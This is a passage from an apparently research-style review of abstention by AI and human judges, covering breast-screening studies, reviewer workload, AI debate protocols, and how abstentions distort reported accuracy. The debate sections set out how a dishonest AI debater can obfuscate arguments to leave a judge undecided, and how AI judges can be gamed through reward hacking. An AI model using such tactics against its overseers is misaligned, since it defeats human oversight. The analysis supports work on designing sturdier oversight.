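*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test of the same idea. It simulates a system in which an AI model scores how suspicious each scan looks. The model decides scans with very low or very high scores and refers the rest to a radiologist, who doesn't see its assessment. The table shows the results at two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

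| Reader | Cancers found | Healthy scans cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, yet the combination beat both of them while the AI cleared 63 percent of scans by itself. As in the DeepMind result, the judge with the lower average performance was useful because it decided the right cases, but here it kept those cases instead of receiving them from the other judge.

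German radiologists made the final decision on every scan in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged scans as normal when it was confident and gave no verdict on uncertain ones. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a warning appeared and the radiologist could reconsider. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did so without calling back more women for further tests. They accepted about half of the 2,233 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among roughly 155,000 scans that the AI had tagged as normal.

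Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this comparison depends on statistical corrections. Some of the extra cancers were also at a very early stage and might never have caused harm. A randomized trial in Sweden supports the main finding, although its AI had a slightly different role, deciding whether one or two radiologists should read a scan and marking suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that this screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent under standard double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also reduced scan-reading work by 44 percent.

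The German warning system avoids the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found, at least in part because radiologists commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. Developers of oversight systems could easily copy this step. The feedback will be harder to copy, because biopsies and later scans eventually show which verdict was right, while few oversight judgments are ever checked this way.

### How much can reviewers handle?

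Escalated items take longer to review than the rest. In the German study, radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Automating the tagged scans, which were 59 percent of the total, would therefore save only about 46 percent of the reading time.

The DeepMind raters were also slow, managing about 15 ratings an hour when they had evidence to read. At five or six ratings per sentence, they would need about 100 hours for the 280 doubtful sentences. The system would then get 69 more sentences right than the AI alone, so each additional correct label would take about an hour and a half of work. That is little work for a test that decides whether to release a model, but a lot for one training example among millions.

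Further checks can take more time than AI saves on the first review. In Norway's breast screening program, two radiologists read every scan. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that replacing one of them with AI would save 3.3 working years a year. But if the share of women called back for further tests rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, those tests would take an extra 4.6 working years. An AI judge that declines many cases can likewise increase the total workload if reviewers often refer those cases to specialists.

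If more items arrive than reviewers can decide, the delay grows without limit. Suppose a judge passes on 1,500 items a day and the reviewers can handle 1,200. After ten days, 3,000 items are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half days. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore lets the penalty for deferring depend on the state of the queue. Under Chow's rule, the judge then needs less confidence to give a verdict when reviewers are busy. But this means the AI judge would give more verdicts it is unsure of during a surge, which may be a sign that something has gone wrong with the model it is checking.

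A more accurate AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that if applications to a review agency triple while its error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half. People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. This is a bigger worry when people check the verdicts the DeepMind AI was sure about than when they check the doubtful items, where it was wrong 40 percent of the time.

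Fatigue can remove the reviewer's advantage over the AI judge. One of the simulated reviewers in the study by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues starts at 80 percent accuracy, warms up to 95 percent and then falls towards 50 percent as the work accumulates. An AI judge that is right on 60 percent of the hard items should pass them to this reviewer early in the shift and keep them later on. A gate trained to account for workload did better than standard methods on four sets of images. However, the fatigue was simulated, and every item tired the reviewer equally. A queue of only hard items may tire people faster, and mixing in items with known answers would show whether it does.

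### When the last judge can't tell either

Some items will remain unresolved however good the reviewers are. The median physician in Philipp and colleagues' study abstained on about 14 percent of answers to the hardest questions. If an AI judge passes on 15 percent of its items and reviewers abstain on 14 percent of those, about 2 percent of all items will have no verdict, or about 2,000 a day for a system that handles 100,000.

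The operator needs a default for these items, and can block them, release them or hold them until more information arrives. Take the earlier example of a judge that screens a chatbot's replies, with a loss of 10 for releasing a harmful reply and 1 for blocking a good one. Suppose holding a reply adds a loss of 0.3 for the delay, new information then settles half of the held replies correctly, and the operator releases or blocks the rest, whichever has the lower expected loss.

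| Default | 2% chance of harm | 20% chance of harm | 50% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Block | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hold | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

Holding is best only in the middle column, and only because new information often arrives. If that information settled only a quarter of the held replies, the loss from holding there would be 0.9 and blocking would be better. If nobody is responsible for finding the information, holding a reply has the same result as blocking it but takes longer.

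German breast screening puts uncertain cases on hold effectively because doubt leads to a specific next step that produces new evidence. If either of the two radiologists reading a scan finds it suspicious, at least three radiologists discuss it. If they still suspect cancer, the woman comes back for an ultrasound or other tests.

No single default suits every case that an AI judge passes on. A person chatting with a model can't wait long for a reply, so the operator has to either block it or release it. An AI agent that wants to delete a database can usually wait, but stopping it halfway through moving the data could do more damage than letting it finish. When the judge is comparing a pair of responses for training data, the operator can leave the pair out and lose little.

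Whatever the default, the system should record that no judge reached a verdict. Otherwise a reply that it blocked out of caution may later enter the training data as an example of a harmful one.

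## Abstention by the judge of a debate

In an AI debate, two systems argue before a judge, whose verdict determines which one gets the reward. If an undecided debate earns a higher reward than a defeat, the losing side can learn in training to confuse the judge. Abstention can therefore make later debates harder to judge, which doesn't happen when a radiologist can't decide about a scan.

### How AI debate works

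*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In later experiments, the judge is often an AI model weaker than the debaters.

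Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the code and the other looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic objects to a single step, which calls a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check the version number.

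In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions whose full arguments would take too long to read. But the original proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They discovered how common it could be when they had people debate physics questions before judges who knew less physics.

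Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A standard test can show that it has smaller factors, but finding them is much harder. The honest debater relies on this test. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore no factors at all. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but not which one. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, almost every individual claim will be true.

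Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one therefore proves little. But they could construct obfuscated arguments without such an obvious warning sign for every physics question they studied. The recipe is as follows:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong.
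2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Defend each of these two points in the same way, and repeat.

The debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. In a version with formal logic, each round doubles the number of steps, and exactly one step is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, so a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the false one.

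An honest argument can look much the same. Two of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half had been written out. If such an argument needs 60 steps and the judge is independently 99 percent sure of each, the judge can be only 55 percent sure that they all hold. Whether the claim is true or false, one debater insists that there is a flaw somewhere and nearly every step the judge checks is correct, so "I can't tell" is an accurate answer.

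### Debates that stall or keep swinging

Judges can also be unable to decide even when no one lies. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simple model in which each argument reveals one true fact. The judge draws the right conclusion from the facts revealed so far but will only listen to a fixed number of them. They find three types of question on which debate does badly.

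Some questions are unfair to one side of a debate. If a claim is true only when 20 conditions all hold, its defender has to demonstrate all 20, which can't be done in ten turns, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

In other debates, the outcome is uncertain until the end. Suppose the question is whether the result of a long calculation is positive, and each dropped minus sign reverses the answer. If every sign is as likely to be missing as not, the judge stays at 50 percent until the last one is checked. If missing signs are rare, the judge assumes after each discovery that there are no more, and swings from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. A confidence threshold would make the judge abstain in the first case but not in the second.

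Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for the second case by seeing whether the result depends heavily on who speaks last. If it does, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. An operator could run the debate in both speaking orders and treat conflicting verdicts as an abstention, much as SCOPE does when an AI judge's preference changes with the order of the answers.

The third problem is stalling. A debater points out an unlikely difficulty that has an equally unlikely solution, and the opponent has to use a turn to explain the solution. If the debater raises enough of these objections, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the main argument.

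Kovařík and Carey mention that a judge could be allowed to ignore suspicious or uninformative debates, but they don't analyse how debaters would respond.

### What should an undecided debate pay?

A small made-up game shows how they might respond. One debater has to defend a false claim in front of an honest judge. If it argues plainly, it wins 20 percent of the time and otherwise loses. If it obfuscates, the judge is undecided 60 percent of the time, and otherwise it loses. A win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and an undecided debate pays $d$. Arguing plainly earns 0.2 on average and obfuscating earns $0.6d$, so obfuscation is better when

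$$0.6d > 0.2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A draw in a zero-sum game normally gives each side half a point, which is enough to make obfuscation worthwhile.

Forcing the judge to choose doesn't solve the problem. If a judge that can't tell which side is right has to flip a coin, the obfuscating debater wins 30 percent of its debates, which gives it the same average score as if a draw earned half a point. But the judge also accepts 30 percent of the false claims, whereas if it could abstain, it would accept none of the obfuscated ones.

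Developers could discard undecided debates, as the 2017 film-clip study did with pairs that raters couldn't compare. But many training methods reinforce whatever scores above a model's average, and under those methods discarding a debate has the same effect as giving the debater its average score. For a debater that wins half of its debates, $d$ is again 0.5.

Obfuscation becomes worthwhile for a dishonest debater when $d$, the reward for an undecided result, exceeds the chance of winning with plain lies divided by the chance of forcing an undecided result. If honest opponents improve until plain lies succeed only 5 percent of the time, that threshold falls to 0.08. The reward for an undecided result may therefore have to shrink as debates get better at exposing plain lies, or it will encourage obfuscation.

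### Putting the burden of proof on one side

Counting an undecided debate as a loss for whoever made the claim removes the reward for obfuscating a false claim, but it rewards the opponent for obfuscating when the claim is true. Under this rule, the debater in the example would do better to argue plainly. The table assumes that a critic who attacks a true claim has the same chances as the defender of a false one.

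| Points for an undecided debate | False claim: defender argues plainly | False claim: defender obfuscates | True claim: critic argues plainly | True claim: critic obfuscates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One point to the critic | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nothing to either | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the claimant bears the burden of proof, the critic triples its average score by obfuscating. Even when the critic is honest, this burden puts true claims that are hard to defend at a disadvantage, because a judge may be unable to follow a long but correct argument. If debaters can choose what to claim, they will learn to prefer claims that are easy to defend.

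Giving neither debater a reward when the judge abstains seems to remove both incentives, but the game is then no longer zero-sum, and the theory of debate assumes that it is. If training compares the two debaters' scores, 0–0 is a draw again. An honest debater also gets no reward for a true claim that the judge can't follow.

Placing the burden of proof on the claimant can still be sensible when accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one, for instance when an AI agent claims that it is safe to delete a database. The operator can also separate the debaters' scores from the decision about the claim, so that an unresolved debate counts as a loss for the claimant but is recorded as "undecided" and reviewed by a person.

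### Asking for another round

A judge can ask to hear more before deciding whether to abstain. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters and judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from it. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue the debate.

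The judges were right in 84 percent of the debates, compared with 74 percent in "consultancy", where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8 percent, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

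Another round helps if it brings new evidence, as it did when the judges hadn't read the story. It is less useful against an obfuscated argument, because the debater can add more steps, and it gives a stalling debater more time. Barnes and Christiano dealt with endless debates by deducting a small part of a debater's score when it wanted to examine another part of the argument. The debate ended if neither debater would accept the deduction. This discourages stalling, but it doesn't help an honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is.

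### Reporting a probability

The judges in the 2023 experiment never had to declare a winner, because their final probabilities were the verdict. Their score was

$$\log_2(p) - 0.05t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability of the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. As with other proper scoring rules, judges do best on average by stating what they really believe. The charge for another round is small. It cancels out the gain from raising the probability of the right answer from 80 to about 83 percent.

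A judge who reports a probability of 55 percent gives information that an abstention would lose, and an operator can decide later which probabilities are high enough to act on. Michael and colleagues hoped that the judge's uncertainty would make debate fail gracefully when the arguments became too complex. This requires good calibration, but when their judges were at least 95 percent confident, they were right only 88 percent of the time.

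A score that makes the judge honest can also reward debaters for confusing the judge. In this experiment, each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to their answer. Suppose the judge in the made-up game ends at 90 percent for the winner of a decided debate and 50 percent for each side of an undecided one. The winner then scores −0.15, the loser −3.32 and each side of an undecided debate −1. On a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, an undecided debate is worth 0.73, more than twice the level at which obfuscation becomes worthwhile. Using the probability itself as the score would reduce this to 0.5, which is still above that level.

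Debaters can state probabilities too. Barnes and Christiano found that this rewards exaggeration if the judge just picks the better answer each time. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and an honest debater says so while a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. The dishonest debater's answer will look better 98 percent of the time. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.03 points on the honest one when the claim is true but loses 7.6 when it is false, so exaggeration loses on average.

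### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and give one debater the sole job of stating probabilities. They published the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and divides the argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
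4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In each round, the protocol compares the estimate for the chosen subclaim with the estimates for the parts meant to support it. In the last round, it compares the estimate with the person's judgment.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of a large number into ten ranges and falsely claims that none of them contains a factor. Neither debater knows which range contains one. In an ordinary debate, the honest side would have to choose a range to attack and would usually choose wrongly. The estimator can instead say that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover will probably pick a range that has none, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover then divides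 that range into ten smaller ones, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore receives very little reward, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

A debater thus honestly states the uncertainty that would otherwise have led the judge to abstain, and this counts against the claim. The rule resembles the burden of proof, but it protects some true claims from an opponent who obfuscates. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where a lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

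For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the question is what most studies show. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most 4 percent. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, $\rho = 100$, and a 1 percent chance of error in each step could make it certain that the proof contains an error.

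The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. It therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for messier evidence. Stability also affects how many debates are needed before training gets a useful signal. That number grows roughly as $\rho$ to the power of the number of rounds, so with three rounds it is on the order of 64 for $\rho = 4$ and a million for $\rho = 100$.

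The guarantees hold on average, not for every question, and it is unclear how well they carry over to real models. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test, using language models trained by reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### When debate helped a weaker judge

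Simpler forms of debate have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model answer programming problems and logic puzzles and defend its answers. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged each answer correct or incorrect. They compared this with consultancy, which here meant the same set-up without a critic.

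The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score high by accepting every answer.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
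| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the first three pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The Opus judge was a partial exception because it was initially too strict, and its largest change was to accept more correct answers.

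Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. A judge that does this has little basis for a verdict, but its answer doesn't show that. Elasky and colleagues describe the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version of the work that adds mathematics.

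Further rounds made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. Unlike the judges in the 2023 experiment, they could see the whole problem from the start, so later rounds had less to add. An undecided judge who can see the whole problem would probably gain more from a better critic than from another round.

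Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptance is the more serious error in training because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. An abstention that gives the claimant no reward also only withholds a reward, so their argument supports abstaining over accepting a doubtful answer. The argument is weaker if rewards are always withheld from the same kind of answer. For example, a model that is never rewarded for true claims with long arguments will eventually stop making them.

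### Resolving the disagreement together

Another way to avoid undecided debates is to have the two systems try to agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that initially disagree look for the point on which their disagreement depends. The discussion lasts up to five turns, and in each turn both models can keep their own answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge sees the discussion and gives the final answer.

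On 620 difficult questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, the judges were right 62.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 49.2 percent after an ordinary debate and 57.0 percent when the models explained their answers separately. However, the better model in each pair had been right 64.6 percent of the time before any discussion, so an operator who knew which model that was could have been right slightly more often by using its answer.

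The models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. More than a third of those answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". A judge who abstained only when the models still disagreed would catch almost none of these wrong answers, because the models' agreement makes them look settled.

The method also removes the incentive to obfuscate only by assuming that both models follow the instruction to look for the truth. Its advantage over ordinary debate disappeared with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate. It seems most useful when an operator trusts the models to look for the truth but has only a weak judge.

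### The missing experiment

None of the experiments reviewed here let the judge of a debate abstain. The case for a low payoff therefore rests on the incentives in simple games. It is unknown how often trained debaters would learn to obfuscate or how well they would do it.

A good test would need to train the debaters, because models that are only prompted to debate haven't learned how an undecided result is rewarded. Training can make a large difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model trained on mathematics tasks with rewards from an AI judge. The rewards kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training through debate reduced this problem, but the debaters, too, were learning what persuades a judge.

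Researchers could train several pairs of debaters on questions with known answers, with a reward of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 for an undecided debate, and include a group whose judge must pick a winner. If the share of undecided debates rose with the reward, mainly where one side was defending a false claim, the debaters would be using abstention to avoid losing. The share of true claims left undecided would measure how much allowing abstention hurts honest debaters.

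## When the abstained cases are the hard ones

A judge that abstains on the hardest items can score well on the rest. Suppose an AI judge screens 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. It abstains on 60, and 30 of those are harmful. It catches 18 of the other 20 harmful outputs. Its operator can truthfully report a detection rate of 90 percent at 94 percent coverage. But if the operator releases the 60 outputs, the system has caught only 18 of the 50 harmful ones, or 36 percent. Blocking the 60 would stop 48 of the 50 harmful outputs, but also 30 harmless ones.

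The 90 percent is misleading because the judge abstained on 60 percent of the harmful outputs but only about 3 percent of the good ones. An output it abstained on therefore has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, compared with 2 percent for one it judged.

### Missing verdicts as missing data

Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem, and the available remedies depend on why the data are missing. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) applies the standard classification of these reasons to forensic examiners who don't reach a conclusion. The table adapts it to AI judges.

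| Pattern | What decides whether a verdict is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the item | A server drops one request in 50 |
| Missing at random | Only facts on record | The judge abstains more often in Yoruba than in English, but at random within each language |
| Not missing at random | The missing verdict itself | The judge abstains where it would have been wrong |

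An operator can ignore the dropped requests and correct for the languages. Suppose 500 items are in English and 500 are in Yoruba. The judge decides 480 of the English items, with 95 percent accuracy, and 250 of the Yoruba items, with 70 percent accuracy. Its accuracy on all the decided items is 86 percent. Weighting the two languages equally lowers that to 82.5 percent, a fair estimate for all 1,000 items.

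No such correction works in the last row, because the missing verdicts are the ones needed to measure the problem. This is normal for a judge that abstains sensibly, since it withholds the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The AI rater in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, for example, was much less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. As a judge gets better at choosing when to abstain, we can infer less from its remaining verdicts about the items it left out.

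### Three ways to count an abstention

In *Agreement Metrics*, Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to treat abstentions and show that each measures something different. The last column shows the result of applying each one to the 50 harmful outputs.

| Treatment | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude abstentions | How good are the verdicts that the judge gives? | 90% caught |
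| Recode them as negative | How much does the judge catch if "can't tell" means "not harmful"? | 36% caught |
| Keep them as a third class | What happens to all the harmful outputs? | 18 caught, 2 missed, 30 undecided |

Their own example has 100 items, which a person and an AI judge each mark as "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". Both give a verdict on 70 items and agree on 50 of those, or 71 percent. If abstentions are recoded as "unmet", they agree on 70 of the 100, but that total includes ten items that one marked "unmet" and the other "cannot assess". If "cannot assess" is kept as a third class, agreement drops to 60 percent.

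Recoding an abstention as "unmet" can also help or hurt the model under evaluation, depending on the criterion. The model loses points if the criterion is "cites its sources", but if the criterion is "contains dangerous instructions", its answer is treated as containing none.

The 24 papers in their survey rarely make this choice explicit. Eleven of the papers mainly concern graded scores and seven concern comparisons between outputs, where ties raise the same problem. RAGAS, a tool for checking answers against retrieved documents, mentions insufficient information in its prompts but doesn't report it as a separate result. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore propose a checklist of eleven practices:

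1. Name the type of verdict, such as yes or no, a comparison or a grade.
2. For yes-or-no verdicts, report only one of five common correlation measures, because all five give the same number.
3. Report accuracy together with Cohen's kappa.
4. Publish the full table of the judge's verdicts against people's, or at least precision and recall.
5. Explain how the analysis handles criteria on which all the verdicts are the same.
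6. Next to every number, state how it treats abstentions, ties and invalid replies.
7. Report how often each of these occurs.
8. If abstentions are excluded, report coverage too, and check whether they go with difficulty, criterion, prompt or judge model.
9. If abstention is a class of its own, state how heavily each kind of disagreement counts.
10. State whether the figure averages over verdicts, criteria or whole items.
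11. For a panel of judges, report one measure of agreement and a separate table for each judge.

The abstention rate is worth reporting even when accuracy looks stable. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, a change in the rate is often the first visible sign of an unstable prompt or a new mix of items. But a developer could follow all eleven practices and still not know how the judge would have done on the items it abstained on.

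### How bad could the missing verdicts be?

Simple arithmetic gives the limits. Let $C$ be coverage and $A$ selective accuracy. The judge has given correct verdicts on a share $CA$ of all items. It abstained on a share $1 - C$, and if it had been forced to decide, it might have got all of those wrong or all of them right. Its overall accuracy under forced choice would therefore satisfy

$$CA \;\leq\; \text{overall accuracy} \;\leq\; CA + (1 - C).$$

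If a judge has 80 percent coverage and 95 percent selective accuracy, its accuracy on all cases would be at least 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 percent, if it got every abstained case wrong, and at most 96 percent if it got them all right. The gap between these limits always equals the abstention rate, so higher selective accuracy doesn't narrow it.

These limits can show that a ranking of judges is unsupported. Suppose one judge has 90 percent coverage and 92 percent selective accuracy, and a second has 70 percent coverage and 97 percent selective accuracy. The second looks better if abstentions are left out, but its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 68 to 98 percent, compared with 83 to 93 percent for the first.

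An operator can narrow the range by making assumptions. Suppose the judge with limits of 76 and 96 percent would do at least as well as a coin flip on the items it declined to judge, but no better than it did on the rest. The range then shrinks to 86 to 95 percent. The coin-flip assumption is risky in oversight, because someone may have written the output to mislead the judge, which could then do worse than chance.

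Overall accuracy can also be the wrong thing to bound. If the judge in the opening example made no mistakes besides missing two harmful outputs, its overall accuracy is between 93.8 and 99.8 percent. But if the operator releases all 60 outputs the judge abstained on without knowing how many are harmful, the share of harmful outputs caught could be anywhere from 22.5 percent (18 of 80) to 90 percent (18 of 20).

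### When "don't know" hides an unpopular view

Surveys on race show that the people who abstain can lean to one side. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, analysed a 1992 American survey that asked whether the government in Washington should see to it that black and white children go to the same schools. An opening filter question let people say they had no opinion, and 35.3 percent did. Of those who answered, 49.4 percent were in favour.

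Berinsky suspected that some opponents of integration had abstained because they feared sounding racist. To test this, he estimated two equations together, one for whether a person answers and one for which side they take. If the unmeasured influences on the two are unrelated, abstainers are like the people who answered and have the same measured characteristics. Berinsky found a correlation of 0.75, meaning that the unmeasured influences that made people more willing to answer also made them more likely to support integration. After correcting for this, he estimated support at 35.9 percent.

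The worst-case limits on support are 32 percent, if every abstainer was opposed, and 67 percent, if every abstainer was in favour. The corrected figure is near the bottom of that range. Taken as an estimate for everyone in the survey, it implies that only about 11 percent of the abstainers were in favour. That is a lot to infer about people who gave no answer, and it depends on the statistical model being right.

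Berinsky therefore tried the method on a case with a known outcome, the 1989 election for mayor of New York. In a poll that ended the day before the vote, David Dinkins, who was black, had 56.4 percent of the support for the two main candidates, while 14 percent of voters were undecided. Dinkins won with 51.2 percent of the two-party vote. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3 percent without the correction and 51.8 percent with it. This is good support for the method, but one election can't rule out other explanations, such as undecided voters making up their minds late.

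Most people who abstain in surveys probably aren't hiding an opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien found that people who knew less about politics were more likely to choose "don't know", which suggests ignorance rather than embarrassment. In AI oversight, the risk that raters hide their opinions is greatest on items where one verdict is awkward to give. A rater who finds a reply about immigration harmless, but expects the employer to disagree, may choose "can't tell". The developer would then lose verdicts mostly from one side.

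### How abstention can widen the gaps between groups

An abstention threshold that raises a model's average accuracy can lower its accuracy for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. For instance, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model reading chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

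As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Results for the group with the lowest accuracy varied:

- On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for that group fell.
- On X-rays, bird photographs and toxic comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65 to 75 percent when coverage dropped to half, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77 to 95 percent. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

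A made-up example shows how abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on the verdicts it still gives. Suppose a model sees 100 patients with fluid but no tube and is right about 40 of them. Because the missing tube misleads it, it is confident in 45 of its 60 wrong verdicts but in only 15 of its 40 right ones. If it abstains whenever it isn't confident, it gives 60 verdicts and 15 are right, so accuracy falls from 40 to 25 percent.

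Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. They score each verdict as the model's confidence if the verdict is right and as the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. If the distribution of these scores is symmetric and roughly bell-shaped, abstaining more always raises accuracy for groups where the model is right more than half the time and lowers it for groups where the model is right less than half the time.

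They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong verdicts but abstained without regard to group. The real models did considerably worse on the worst group. When they trained the models to do well on their worst group from the start, abstaining raised accuracy for every group. That training requires group labels, which developers often don't have.

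These were image and text classifiers from 2020, so the sizes of the gaps won't carry over to current AI judges. The mechanism could, since an AI judge can also rely on a misleading cue, such as a confident tone. When it does, it is confidently wrong about the hard items, so it doesn't abstain on them.

### "Inconclusive" in the crime lab

Forensic scientists have argued about abstentions for years, because American courts consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit evidence. A firearms examiner compares two cartridge cases under a microscope and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result. Researchers test examiners with cartridge cases whose origin the researchers know.

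Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, collected 1,811 comparisons from 228 examiners.

| | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 1 | 59 |
| Different guns | 5 | 572 | 323 |

The examiners made only six outright errors. But for comparisons of different guns, where a mistake could incriminate an innocent person, the error rate depends almost entirely on how the 323 inconclusive results are counted. It is 0.9 percent if they are left out, 0.6 percent if they count as correct and 36 percent if they count as errors. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, considers leaving them out inappropriate. It considers counting them as correct useful for measuring individual examiners, and says that counting them as errors reflects the error rate of the whole process.

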